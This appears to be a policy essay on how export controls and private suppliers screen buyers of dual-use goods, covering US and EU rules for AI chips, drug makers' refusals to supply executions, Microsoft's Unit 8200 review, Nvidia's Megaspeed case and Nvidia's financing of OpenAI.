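In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of most dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's duties depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Those duties can also depend on the recipient's other activities, such as helping to finance a weapons project.

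### Lasers for a bakery

Suppose a small bakery abroad orders several sophisticated lasers from an American company. (The bureau uses this order as an example of a suspicious one.)

The company starts by classifying the lasers. The Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical properties, such as a laser's wavelength and power. Goods that come under the regulations but match no entry on the list get the label EAR99. The company may classify the lasers itself, but if it makes a mistake, it still needs any licence the correct classification requires.

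The company next checks the destination. At this stage, all it has learned about the bakery is its address. Each entry on the list gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. An X under one of those reasons for the destination country means that the company needs a licence unless it qualifies for an exception.

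The company then checks the end user and the end use, which Part 744 of the regulations covers. Unlike the earlier rules, which the bureau calls "product controls", these rules prohibit activities. They apply to everything under the regulations, including EAR99 goods, which match no entry on the list. A pump that anyone else in the country could buy without a licence may therefore need one if it is going to a missile factory. The exceptions that relax the product controls are mostly unavailable under Part 744.

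The US government assesses some individual buyers once, on behalf of every seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security puts an organisation on its Entity List when it can point to "articulable facts" showing that the organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Exporters then need a licence for many or all sales to that organisation.

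The bakery is presumably not on the list, so the company has to rely on what it knows. MassPoint, a law firm, quotes the regulations' definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or from wilful avoidance of them. This definition seems broader than the Supreme Court's test in the deep-fryer case, which required deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. An exporter who reads the bakery's order, notices that it is strange and ships the lasers anyway has taken no such steps, but he may still have knowledge under the export rules.

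*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains how an exporter should handle an order such as a bakery's request for lasers. If nothing looks wrong, the exporter may take the customer's word and has no general duty to investigate. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about it and then reconsider the whole sale. If the bakery turns out to make engraved biscuit moulds as a sideline, the sale can go ahead. If it also declines installation, offers cash and seems unsure what the lasers do, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to the bureau.

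The guidance also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. Even so, like the Mishnah's rule on stated purposes, it gives sellers some reason to prefer customers who don't mention the end use.

### Europe's rules for unlisted goods

Like the United States, the European Union has a long list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and exporters need permission to send them out of the Union.

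A listing can require a licence even for a harmless transaction, as Kanetake shows in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*. In 2012 a Dutch virologist needed an export licence to send manuscripts about a modified bird flu virus to a scientific journal in the United States, and the government granted it. The information itself required a licence, whether or not anyone suspected the journal.

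Officials may still license the export of a listed good. Sodium fluoride is used in toothpaste and drinking water but can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin. Britain licensed its export to Syria in January 2012, having found no grounds for refusal, and Germany granted 98 licences for dual-use chemicals to Syria between 1998 and 2011. Critics blamed both governments after the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, but Kanetake notes that there was no credible evidence that exported chemicals had been used in it.

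For goods that are not on the list, the EU has what lawyers call catch-all clauses. The name is a little misleading, because the clauses cover almost any dual-use product but only a few purposes. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that an unlisted item is or may be intended for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
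- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that left an EU country without authorisation.

An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend this duty to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion.

Article 5 sets a similar rule for unlisted cyber-surveillance goods, which the regulation defines as goods specially designed to monitor people covertly through information and telecommunication systems. The forbidden purposes are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters are expected to act on their own due diligence findings. The Falun Gong members' complaint against Cisco describes roughly the kind of sale the article is meant to cover, although the regulation came too late for that case and would not have governed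 an export from California.

Under both articles, an exporter cannot avoid the licence requirement by pointing out that most customers use the product innocently. The product is not on the list because it is ordinary, and the requirement depends entirely on what this buyer intends to do.

### How fast a chip may be

American controls on AI chips start with a test of the product. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, scaled up for operations on longer numbers. The United States set a performance threshold in October 2022 and a year later added a limit on performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from getting round the first threshold by using more chips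 of a smaller size.

A performance threshold is a product test based on what a chip can do, however few people use it that way, so it doesn't measure a use profile. The 2023 rule covered Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for game players, because the card was fast enough to meet the threshold. To judge the card by its use profile, a government would have had to find out how many were running games, and the answer might have changed by the following year. Speed is much easier to establish and doesn't depend on what a buyer says.

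In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security combined a product test with several tests of the buyer. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is within those limits. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform no better than the application states.

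If the chip qualifies, the exporter must provide evidence about the buyer. It must confirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that no barred party will have remote access to them. It must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and physical security, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users whose parent companies are based there. A buyer that rents out computing may not pass models trained on the chips to end users not named in the application unless the bureau agrees.

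For these exports, the product test comes first and determines which customers are considered on their merits. A Chinese children's hospital that wanted a chip above the limits would face the presumption of denial, however harmless its plans. A Chinese cloud company could ask for a chip within the limits and still fail the customer test because one of its renters is a barred party.

One condition limits exports of a chip to China and Macau. The total processing performance they supply may not exceed half of what American customers have received from the same product. This limit concerns neither the chip's speed nor the buyer's character, so a blameless Chinese buyer could be refused because other blameless buyers had used up the allowance.

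### Where the parent company lives

Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule was meant to stop companies there from buying the chips through foreign branches and subsidiaries.

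The rule's status became unclear in May 2025, when the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, had absorbed part of the older requirement. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), the bureau's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied wherever the company operated. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, but may not need one to sell to a German company there.

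The headquarters rule is a customer-level rule in one respect, because the seller has to find out who owns the buyer. But it applies to buyers as a class, whereas the Entity List depends on facts about the individual organisation. Two subsidiaries of the same parent could have very different records, and that difference would matter only under the Entity List.

Companies got around the headquarters rule by renting computing capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there took on Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the bureau that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

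The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, extends the headquarters test to customers who rent computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from the restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI, has about 400 times that capacity.

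The bureau says that renting to such companies on this scale was already illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements contestable, and the quoted advice gives data-centre operators a fair reason to object.

Under the new rule, a chip supplier has to learn about its customer's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau expects the supplier to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether companies from restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying that the supplier is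 then presumed to know of a prohibited use.

The rule also covers changes of use after delivery. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, the operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs permission then. An exemption based on end use covers computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because the bureau does not think these pose the same threat. A company from a restricted country can therefore avoid the restriction on its class of buyers if it uses the chips only for such systems.

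The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

### Judith Thomson's taxi

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson examined judgements of this kind in "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986). In her example, a taxi weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs Smith to swerve into a parked car, and she breaks both legs. She sees that it is a taxi but not which firm it belongs to. The town has two firms, Red Cab and Green Cab, and six of the ten taxis out that night are Red Cab's.

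A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a 60 per cent probability meets that standard. Yet it seems wrong to make Red Cab pay on this evidence. Many people would feel differently if a passer-by had testified that the taxi was red, even if they knew that witnesses often get colours wrong in the dark.

According to Thomson, individualized evidence has a suitable causal connection with the fact in dispute. If the taxi was red, its colour helps to explain why the passer-by says so. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis would have been the same even if a green taxi had caused the crash, so a court that relied on that share alone would be right only by luck. Evidence about a cause of the accident, such as testimony that a particular driver had been drinking before his shift, can also count as individualized.

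Suppose that six of ten data centres in a country pass chips to smugglers. That would be true whether or not the data centre placing today's order is one of the six. The seller would have evidence about this particular buyer if chips were missing from its racks, or if its staff seemed unwilling to open the boxes, as Nvidia felt Megaspeed's staff were.

Thomson was writing about what entitles a court to hold someone liable, so her argument does not transfer directly to export licences. Refusing a licence disadvantages the buyer without finding it guilty of anything. A seller or official deciding on a sale is making a forecast, and it would be odd to ignore the six smugglers just because nobody had yet caught the seventh data centre doing anything wrong, though the same figures would be a poor reason to fine that data centre.

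The headquarters rule also differs from the rule for the five countries because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. If that duty is effective in practice, a Chinese headquarters could cause misuse in any company that has one, rather than just being common among misusers. Even an honest company might have to hand over its computing. This link is better evidence than Red Cab's six taxis, though it is harder to establish how often the state would insist and how far its power reaches into a subsidiary abroad.

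The case against an ordinary Malaysian buyer is closer to Thomson's example. A Malaysian hospital needs a licensed supplier largely because other people in Malaysia, whom it can't control, may have diverted chips. An American-owned company in Malaysia is exempt as long as the reports are filed, even though it hasn't shown that it is any more careful.

### Innocent members and skilled liars

The usual objection to class rules is that they burden people for what others have done. Chip designers are a recent example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies extra procedures for checking what they make and for whom. The November rule tightened these procedures, partly according to where the designer has its headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls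 In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers in Israel, among other places, cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them individually. An Israeli designer faces this obstacle regardless of its own conduct.

How serious the unfairness is depends on how members of the class are treated. Under case-by-case review, the government examines the particular buyer and may approve the sale. Under a presumption of denial, membership comes much closer to deciding the outcome. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) gave data centres another way to be cleared, by letting the government vet them individually and approve them as trusted recipients. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the criteria, an applicant needed a record of, or a credible plan for, good security, compliance with export law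 and respect for human rights, and could have no ties to foreign military users. The November rule abolished this scheme for data centres, though a general programme for validated end users remains.

Defenders of class rules reply that individual checks are easy to evade. An exporter who sees no red flags may rely on what the customer says, and the bureau's list of red flags is public, so a smuggler can read it and then order a plausible quantity, accept installation and pay in the normal way. Some buyers who are blocked under one name evidently try again under another, since the red flags include a new customer whose managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List and a customer who wants goods designed for a company now on it.

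How strong this reply is depends on how well the check works against people who have prepared for it. In an invented example, 10 of the 100 buyers in a suspect class are fronts for smugglers, and each buyer wants one chip. As in the earlier examples, each chip sold brings $1,000 of benefit and each misused chip does $20,000 of damage. The check is assumed to raise no false alarms. If it catches nine of the fronts, selling to everyone else brings $91,000 of benefit and $20,000 of damage, which is far better than refusing the whole class. If the fronts have learned the answers and the check catches only three, the sales bring $97,000 of benefit and $140,000 of damage. Refusing all 100 would then be better, although 90 of them have done nothing wrong.

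But buyers can evade class rules too. Until the headquarters rule, companies from restricted countries could buy through subsidiaries. After it, they could still rent access through data centres, until the remote-access rule. A parent company can hide behind a chain of owners, so applying a class rule can require investigating each buyer's ownership. Class rules are hard to evade only when membership of the class is hard to disguise. The ownership of a well-known Chinese internet company is easy to check, but finding the real owner of a six-month-old company with a rented office in Singapore may be as hard as finding out what the company plans to do.

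It therefore seems reasonable to check buyers in a risky class more closely and to give them a realistic way to pass. Refusing everyone in the class is justified only if the possible harm is severe and the available checks would miss too much of it.

### The buyer at home

An AI lab in California that orders chips for a data centre in Texas is making a domestic purchase, so most of the exporter's questions do not arise. The law can still apply if the seller knows that the chips will go abroad illegally. Otherwise, the bureau does not consider how the lab plans to use them.

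The January rule gives American buyers priority by requiring the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for domestic use. This priority does not depend on what the American customer intends to build or how careful it is.

The November rule has a similar gap for American companies abroad. The monthly reports on their purchases in the five countries must list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the date, and the type, number and performance of the chips. The reports don't have to include which models the buyer is training, how it tests them or what it would do if a test went badly.

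Both rules are meant to keep chips and computing power from foreign adversaries. The danger that Evan Hubinger describes could arise even if every chip were at its declared address, with the company that ordered it. Some people have proposed know-your-customer checks for AI safety, but these export rules do not require a seller to assess whether a lawful domestic buyer develops AI safely. Huang would let the government decide which sales to prohibit, but export policy contains no instruction on whether to sell to an American lab in the United States.

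## General-purpose suppliers that screen or cut off customers

Private companies can usually refuse a sale without a government order, and several makers of mostly harmless goods have turned away buyers they could legally have served. Drug makers faced the simplest case, because the customers they wanted to avoid had announced how they would use the drugs.

### Sedatives for hospitals but not for prisons

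Pentobarbital is a sedative that hospitals use to treat severe epileptic seizures, but a large enough dose stops a person's breathing. American prisons began using it for executions as the last American maker of sodium thiopental, another sedative, left the market around the start of 2011. The Danish company Lundbeck, which supplied the drug's injectable form in the United States, wrote to prison authorities asking them to stop using pentobarbital for executions, but they continued.

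Lundbeck considered withdrawing the drug entirely, but doctors said some patients still needed it. In July 2011 it decided to screen buyers instead. It moved its sales to a single distribution programme that shipped directly to the user, and refused orders from prisons in states that carried out executions by injection. Other buyers had to sign a statement that the drug was for their own use and that they would not pass it on without Lundbeck's permission. Because Lundbeck had never sold directly to prisons, the promise not to pass the drug on mattered at least as much as the refusal.

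Pfizer applied a similar policy to seven drugs in May 2016, after buying a company that made several of them. The seven included the sedative midazolam, the anaesthetic propofol and potassium chloride, which hospitals give to patients whose potassium is too low. Pfizer sold the drugs only to selected wholesalers and direct buyers who agreed not to resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for patients. Hospitals kept their supply under both companies' policies.

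Neither company needed to investigate its customers' intentions, because prisons named the drugs in their execution procedures and newspapers reported the executions. Enforcement was harder, because a prison could buy through someone else or conceal what a particular order was for.

Some prisons responded by turning to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and face lighter federal regulation than manufacturers. In 2013 a Texas pharmacy asked the state to return its pentobarbital after the pharmacy's name became public, but the state kept the drug. Several states then passed laws hiding the identity of suppliers. Other prisons tried different drugs, sometimes with terrible results. In 2014 Arizona used midazolam and a painkiller on Joseph Wood, who took nearly two hours to die. Alabama later executed a man with nitrogen gas, and South Carolina introduced the firing squad.

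Arkansas shows how a known buyer can get around a supplier's rule. In 2017 the distributor McKesson told a court that the state's prison department had bought a Pfizer muscle relaxant without disclosing that it was for executions. McKesson said it had refunded the money and asked for the drug back. A judge barred the state from using the drug, but the Arkansas Supreme Court lifted the order, and the state executed four men the same month. In Nevada, by contrast, the maker of the state's midazolam persuaded a judge in 2018 to block the drug's use a few hours before an execution, which never took place.

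The restrictions probably prevented or delayed some executions. South Carolina carried out none between 2011 and 2024, which its officials blamed on the shortage of drugs. It resumed after a secrecy law helped it buy pentobarbital. Nationally, executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, but courts and juries were also turning against the death penalty, and the number was above 40 again in 2025. For prisoners such as Wood, the refusal of one drug may have led to a worse death with another. Lundbeck and Pfizer could more justifiably say that they refused to take part in executions than that they had stopped them.

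### An intelligence unit's cloud storage

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Cloud storage is a very general-purpose product, but Microsoft's terms forbid using it for mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian also reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit on a separate, secure area within Azure.

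In May 2025, after reviewing its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The newspaper report led to a second review with an outside law firm. Microsoft said it did not look at the stored material, out of respect for customers' privacy. It relied on its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages between staff.

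On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including evidence about the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some subscriptions held by a ministry unit that Smith did not name, but continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. It therefore distinguished between different uses by the same government customer, as well as between customers.

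Microsoft could cut off its service remotely, which a company usually cannot do with a pill or chip it has already sold. Even so, the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and cited intelligence sources who said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official told reporters that the withdrawal had not damaged the military's capabilities. Microsoft stopped supplying storage for a programme it considered a breach of its terms, but there is little sign that this ended the surveillance.

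The first review reached a reassuring conclusion and missed what journalists reported three months later, although Microsoft had relevant records in its own files throughout. A supplier may hold the evidence it needs but not look in the right place until someone outside the company describes what to look for.

### Nvidia's approved buyers

Nvidia has refused customers for a different reason, the danger that its chips would reach China illegally. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan that had passed tougher checks. According to Nair's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, Nvidia's staff visited customers' data centres, verified their contracts and interviewed end users. More than half of its previous customers failed the first review and lost their authorisation to buy,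 though they could change their arrangements and reapply. Many were "neo-clouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing.

The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story. If the story is right, companies that Nvidia knows little about can no longer buy by default. They must satisfy Nvidia first, whereas a list of banned buyers would let them purchase until somebody found a reason to stop them. The change should catch more smugglers, but also turn away more honest companies that keep poor records or cannot arrange interviews with their own customers. The failure rate does not measure the check's accuracy, because it doesn't show how many of the rejected companies were diverting chips.

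Nair reports that Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington, with oversight and political backing from the Commerce Department. Export law already required Nvidia to resolve red flags, but interviewing end users in person seems to go beyond an ordinary check of paperwork.

A second reported measure concerned the customers of Nvidia's customers. The Financial Times reported on 3 November 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter. The requirement reportedly covered new contracts worldwide and came by word of mouth from sales staff. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, and published no written version.

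A cap of this kind would be a weak test of what any buyer does. A cloud company could stay within it while renting to a dangerous Chinese tenant, or exceed it by renting to a hundred harmless ones. Because the cap limits a share rather than an amount, a provider with 10,000 H100 chips could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still comply. The American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence above the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s, so the same provider could satisfy Nvidia and still need a licence. An unwritten cap would also leave a cloud company with nothing to show its lawyers and no clear way to appeal.

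A week after the November rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly blocked server shipments to part of South-east Asia instead of choosing among buyers there. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary while the companies worked out how to comply. The halt apparently applied to Singaporean companies whether or not they had passed the July review.

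Huang testified that Nvidia has little visibility after its direct customers sell their systems on. If the report of the halt is right, Nvidia can prevent the company that assembled a server from shipping it, even if Nvidia may well lose track of the server after it is sold.

### What Nvidia found at Megaspeed

The fullest record of how Nvidia judges a customer concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Nvidia placed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, says that Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023 and that Nvidia approved it within four days. It later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia. Nvidia could have learned something about Huang and her backers in that time, but the new company had no past conduct to examine.

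IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* cites Senator Mike Rounds as saying that Commerce Department investigators asked for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, a month before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Huang told senators that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres had found nothing to support the claims of diversion. But Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, stopped shipments because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to have boxes inspected.

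That was a reasonable use of weak evidence. Unwillingness to open a box does not prove that it is empty, but a supplier can decline further business without proof. Teter may have had more than one reason, though. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a person familiar with a later call, who said Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped dealing with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang.

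It is less clear how well the ban worked. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's finding that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That was five months after Nvidia says it ended all sales and shipments. The import records do not establish when the chips were ordered, which company supplied them or whether Nvidia knew. Nvidia also says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but these would hardly account for a delivery of that size.

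Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually did. An inspector using such a count could find every listed chip and still not know about 50,000 others. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment.

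That same November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be, and that US officials, when it asked them, had not required it to drop Megaspeed. These statements could both be true even though Nvidia had banned Megaspeed on suspicion five months earlier, but they gave readers little reason to suspect that it had. A year later Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* points out that Nvidia usually withdraws this status from companies it no longer deals with.

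Nvidia's own ban restrained only Nvidia and any partners that followed it. The Commerce Department acted much later, putting Megaspeed and six companies it regards as affiliates on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Officials usually refuse licences for sales to listed companies, which also struggle to get spare parts and updates (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that American and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia all inspected its sites without finding violations, and that an investigation in Singapore ended without action against it. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that renting computing power to Chinese clients, as Megaspeed reportedly did for Alibaba, is not in itself illegal. Adding a company to the Entity List requires much less proof than convicting it of a crime.

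### The senators' charges

At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, members of both parties accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of misleading the public. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening charges by Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, and Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* covers much of the questioning. Huang gave his main defence in writing, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026).

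| Charge | Huang's answer | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Warren: he lied in denying that there was evidence of smuggling | Nvidia's investigations at the time did not lead it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips | Huang now accepts that smuggling happens. Nobody has established that he knew this when he denied it |
| Warren: he claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, yet some were turning up in Shanghai | Nvidia's teams found nothing in Malaysia to substantiate diversion, and it is still investigating | Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia hardware in filings about a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang, but has no evidence that Megaspeed sent it there |
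| Warren: Nvidia sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some to military companies | Nvidia sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so | His answer covers only restricted chips, so it does not address sales that the government allowed |
| Rounds: when did Nvidia tell the Commerce Department that it had stopped selling? | He did not know the details | The question is still open |

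Huang's written defence is narrow. It begins "It is my belief that", so it covers only what he believes the company believed. It would be true if Nvidia had sold to a smuggler whom nobody there suspected, even through wilful blindness. It also refers only to customers Nvidia sold to, while much of the dispute concerns chips that reached Megaspeed through hardware partners. The statement could therefore be true even if a great deal of diversion took place.

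Nobody has proved Warren's strongest accusation, that Huang lied to sell chips to Chinese front companies. The evidence of carelessness is better. Nvidia approved a new company in days, sold it billions of dollars' worth of equipment and then gave the government a count that was apparently wrong by tens of thousands of chips.

Huang also had an undisclosed conflict of interest. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports his testimony that he had a relationship with Alice Huang, by then a Megaspeed executive, from late 2024 to early 2026, and that he did not volunteer this to Nvidia's board. Nvidia inspected, banned and publicly vouched for Megaspeed during that period. Huang says he learned of the ban only some time after Teter imposed it. If so, the relationship did not prevent the company from acting against the customer. But he also assured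 the public in November 2025 that there had been no diversion, and the board could not take into account a conflict it had not heard about.

The government's separate check on Megaspeed also ran into difficulties. In late summer 2025 Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of chip export controls, about the investigation. *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that in the following weeks Kessler's staff had to send requests to Nvidia through him or get his approval first. The Justice Department, which was pursuing a criminal case, later asked the staff to pause. Kessler had told them to handle the case by the book. NDTV Profit notes that these events do not establish that Nvidia obtained favourable treatment. Nvidia says Teter did not know of the relationship when he called.

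Nvidia has since said that a committee of independent directors will finish investigating the matter and that another will oversee export compliance. It is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who would report to a board committee. These changes should help, because a reviewer who answers to the sales department or to a chief executive with a personal interest will find it harder to refuse a large customer. But the commercial conflict remains, because Nvidia loses revenue whenever it turns away a buyer, and every part of the company depends on that revenue.

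### Facts that a supplier can check

All three kinds of supplier discriminated among buyers of the same product. A vial of pentobarbital is identical whether it goes to a hospital or a prison, and Nvidia's approved customers received the same chips that its rejected customers had wanted. Many patients needed Pfizer's drugs, which gave the company a good reason not to withdraw them altogether, but it still refused to supply executioners. These cases therefore don't support a supplier's claim that it cannot distinguish between customers because its product is general-purpose.

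However, the suppliers were mostly looking for ordinary facts. Lundbeck had to know whether a buyer was a prison in a state with executions, and Microsoft had to know whether a customer was storing intercepted calls. In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia had to know where the chips were. Such facts can be hard to discover, and a customer may hide them, but an inspector with access to the evidence would recognise them. People who disagree about capital punishment can still agree that a particular order is for an execution.

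Judging whether a developer's AI is unsafe would require different expertise, because even specialists with full access to a system may disagree about it. Nvidia's experience with warehouses is little evidence that the company could make that judgement well.

The effect of a refusal depends partly on how easily the buyer can get the same good from another seller. Unit 8200 could rent storage elsewhere fairly easily. Prisons found it harder to replace their suppliers, especially once all the approved manufacturers had imposed restrictions, and some had to wait years or change their methods. Nvidia's dominance could make its refusal more serious than a storage company's. But a buyer that can still get Nvidia's chips through resellers does not need another chip maker, and Megaspeed's imports in November 2025 suggest that a ban by the manufacturer may not be enough to stop deliveries.

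## What changes when the sale is a negotiated contract with a frontier lab

In a negotiated contract, a seller and one buyer settle the volume, price, timing, financing or design instead of trading on standard terms. Nvidia and OpenAI, for example, have spent more than a year bargaining over how much equipment OpenAI will take, where it will go and who will bear the financial risk. Nvidia could not account for all the chips that went to Megaspeed, but it would have much less excuse for losing track of OpenAI's because it has negotiated these details.

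### Three ways to finance one customer

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Two months later, Nvidia (2025) described the plan as a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems. Equipment on that scale can draw roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw, and this one never became a contract. Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal* (2025) reported in December that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, had conceded that the deal was still not signed. By February 2026 Huang called it "never a commitment".

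Nvidia bought shares in OpenAI. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) puts its stake at $30 billion, out of $122 billion that OpenAI raised at a valuation of $852 billion. At that valuation, Nvidia owned about 3.5 per cent of its customer. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has said the company spends the money it raises mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, so a good part of the $30 billion could come back to Nvidia as revenue.

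The third arrangement concerns a building site. SB Energy, a developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, plans to build a data-centre campus at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover defined parts of the rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults. In its report for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) gives the main terms:

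- The guarantees have a total cap of $105 billion and support leases for about 4.25 gigawatts, which SB Energy will build in nine phases.
- Each guarantee generally starts when its lease does. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in January 2028.
- The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.
- In exchange, the campus will house only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

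According to Nvidia's announcement (2026), OpenAI is the planned customer for the whole campus, about 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to support the remainder. Nvidia also put $1.5 billion into SB Energy. The exclusivity clause keeps other companies' chips out of the buildings but does not reserve them for OpenAI.

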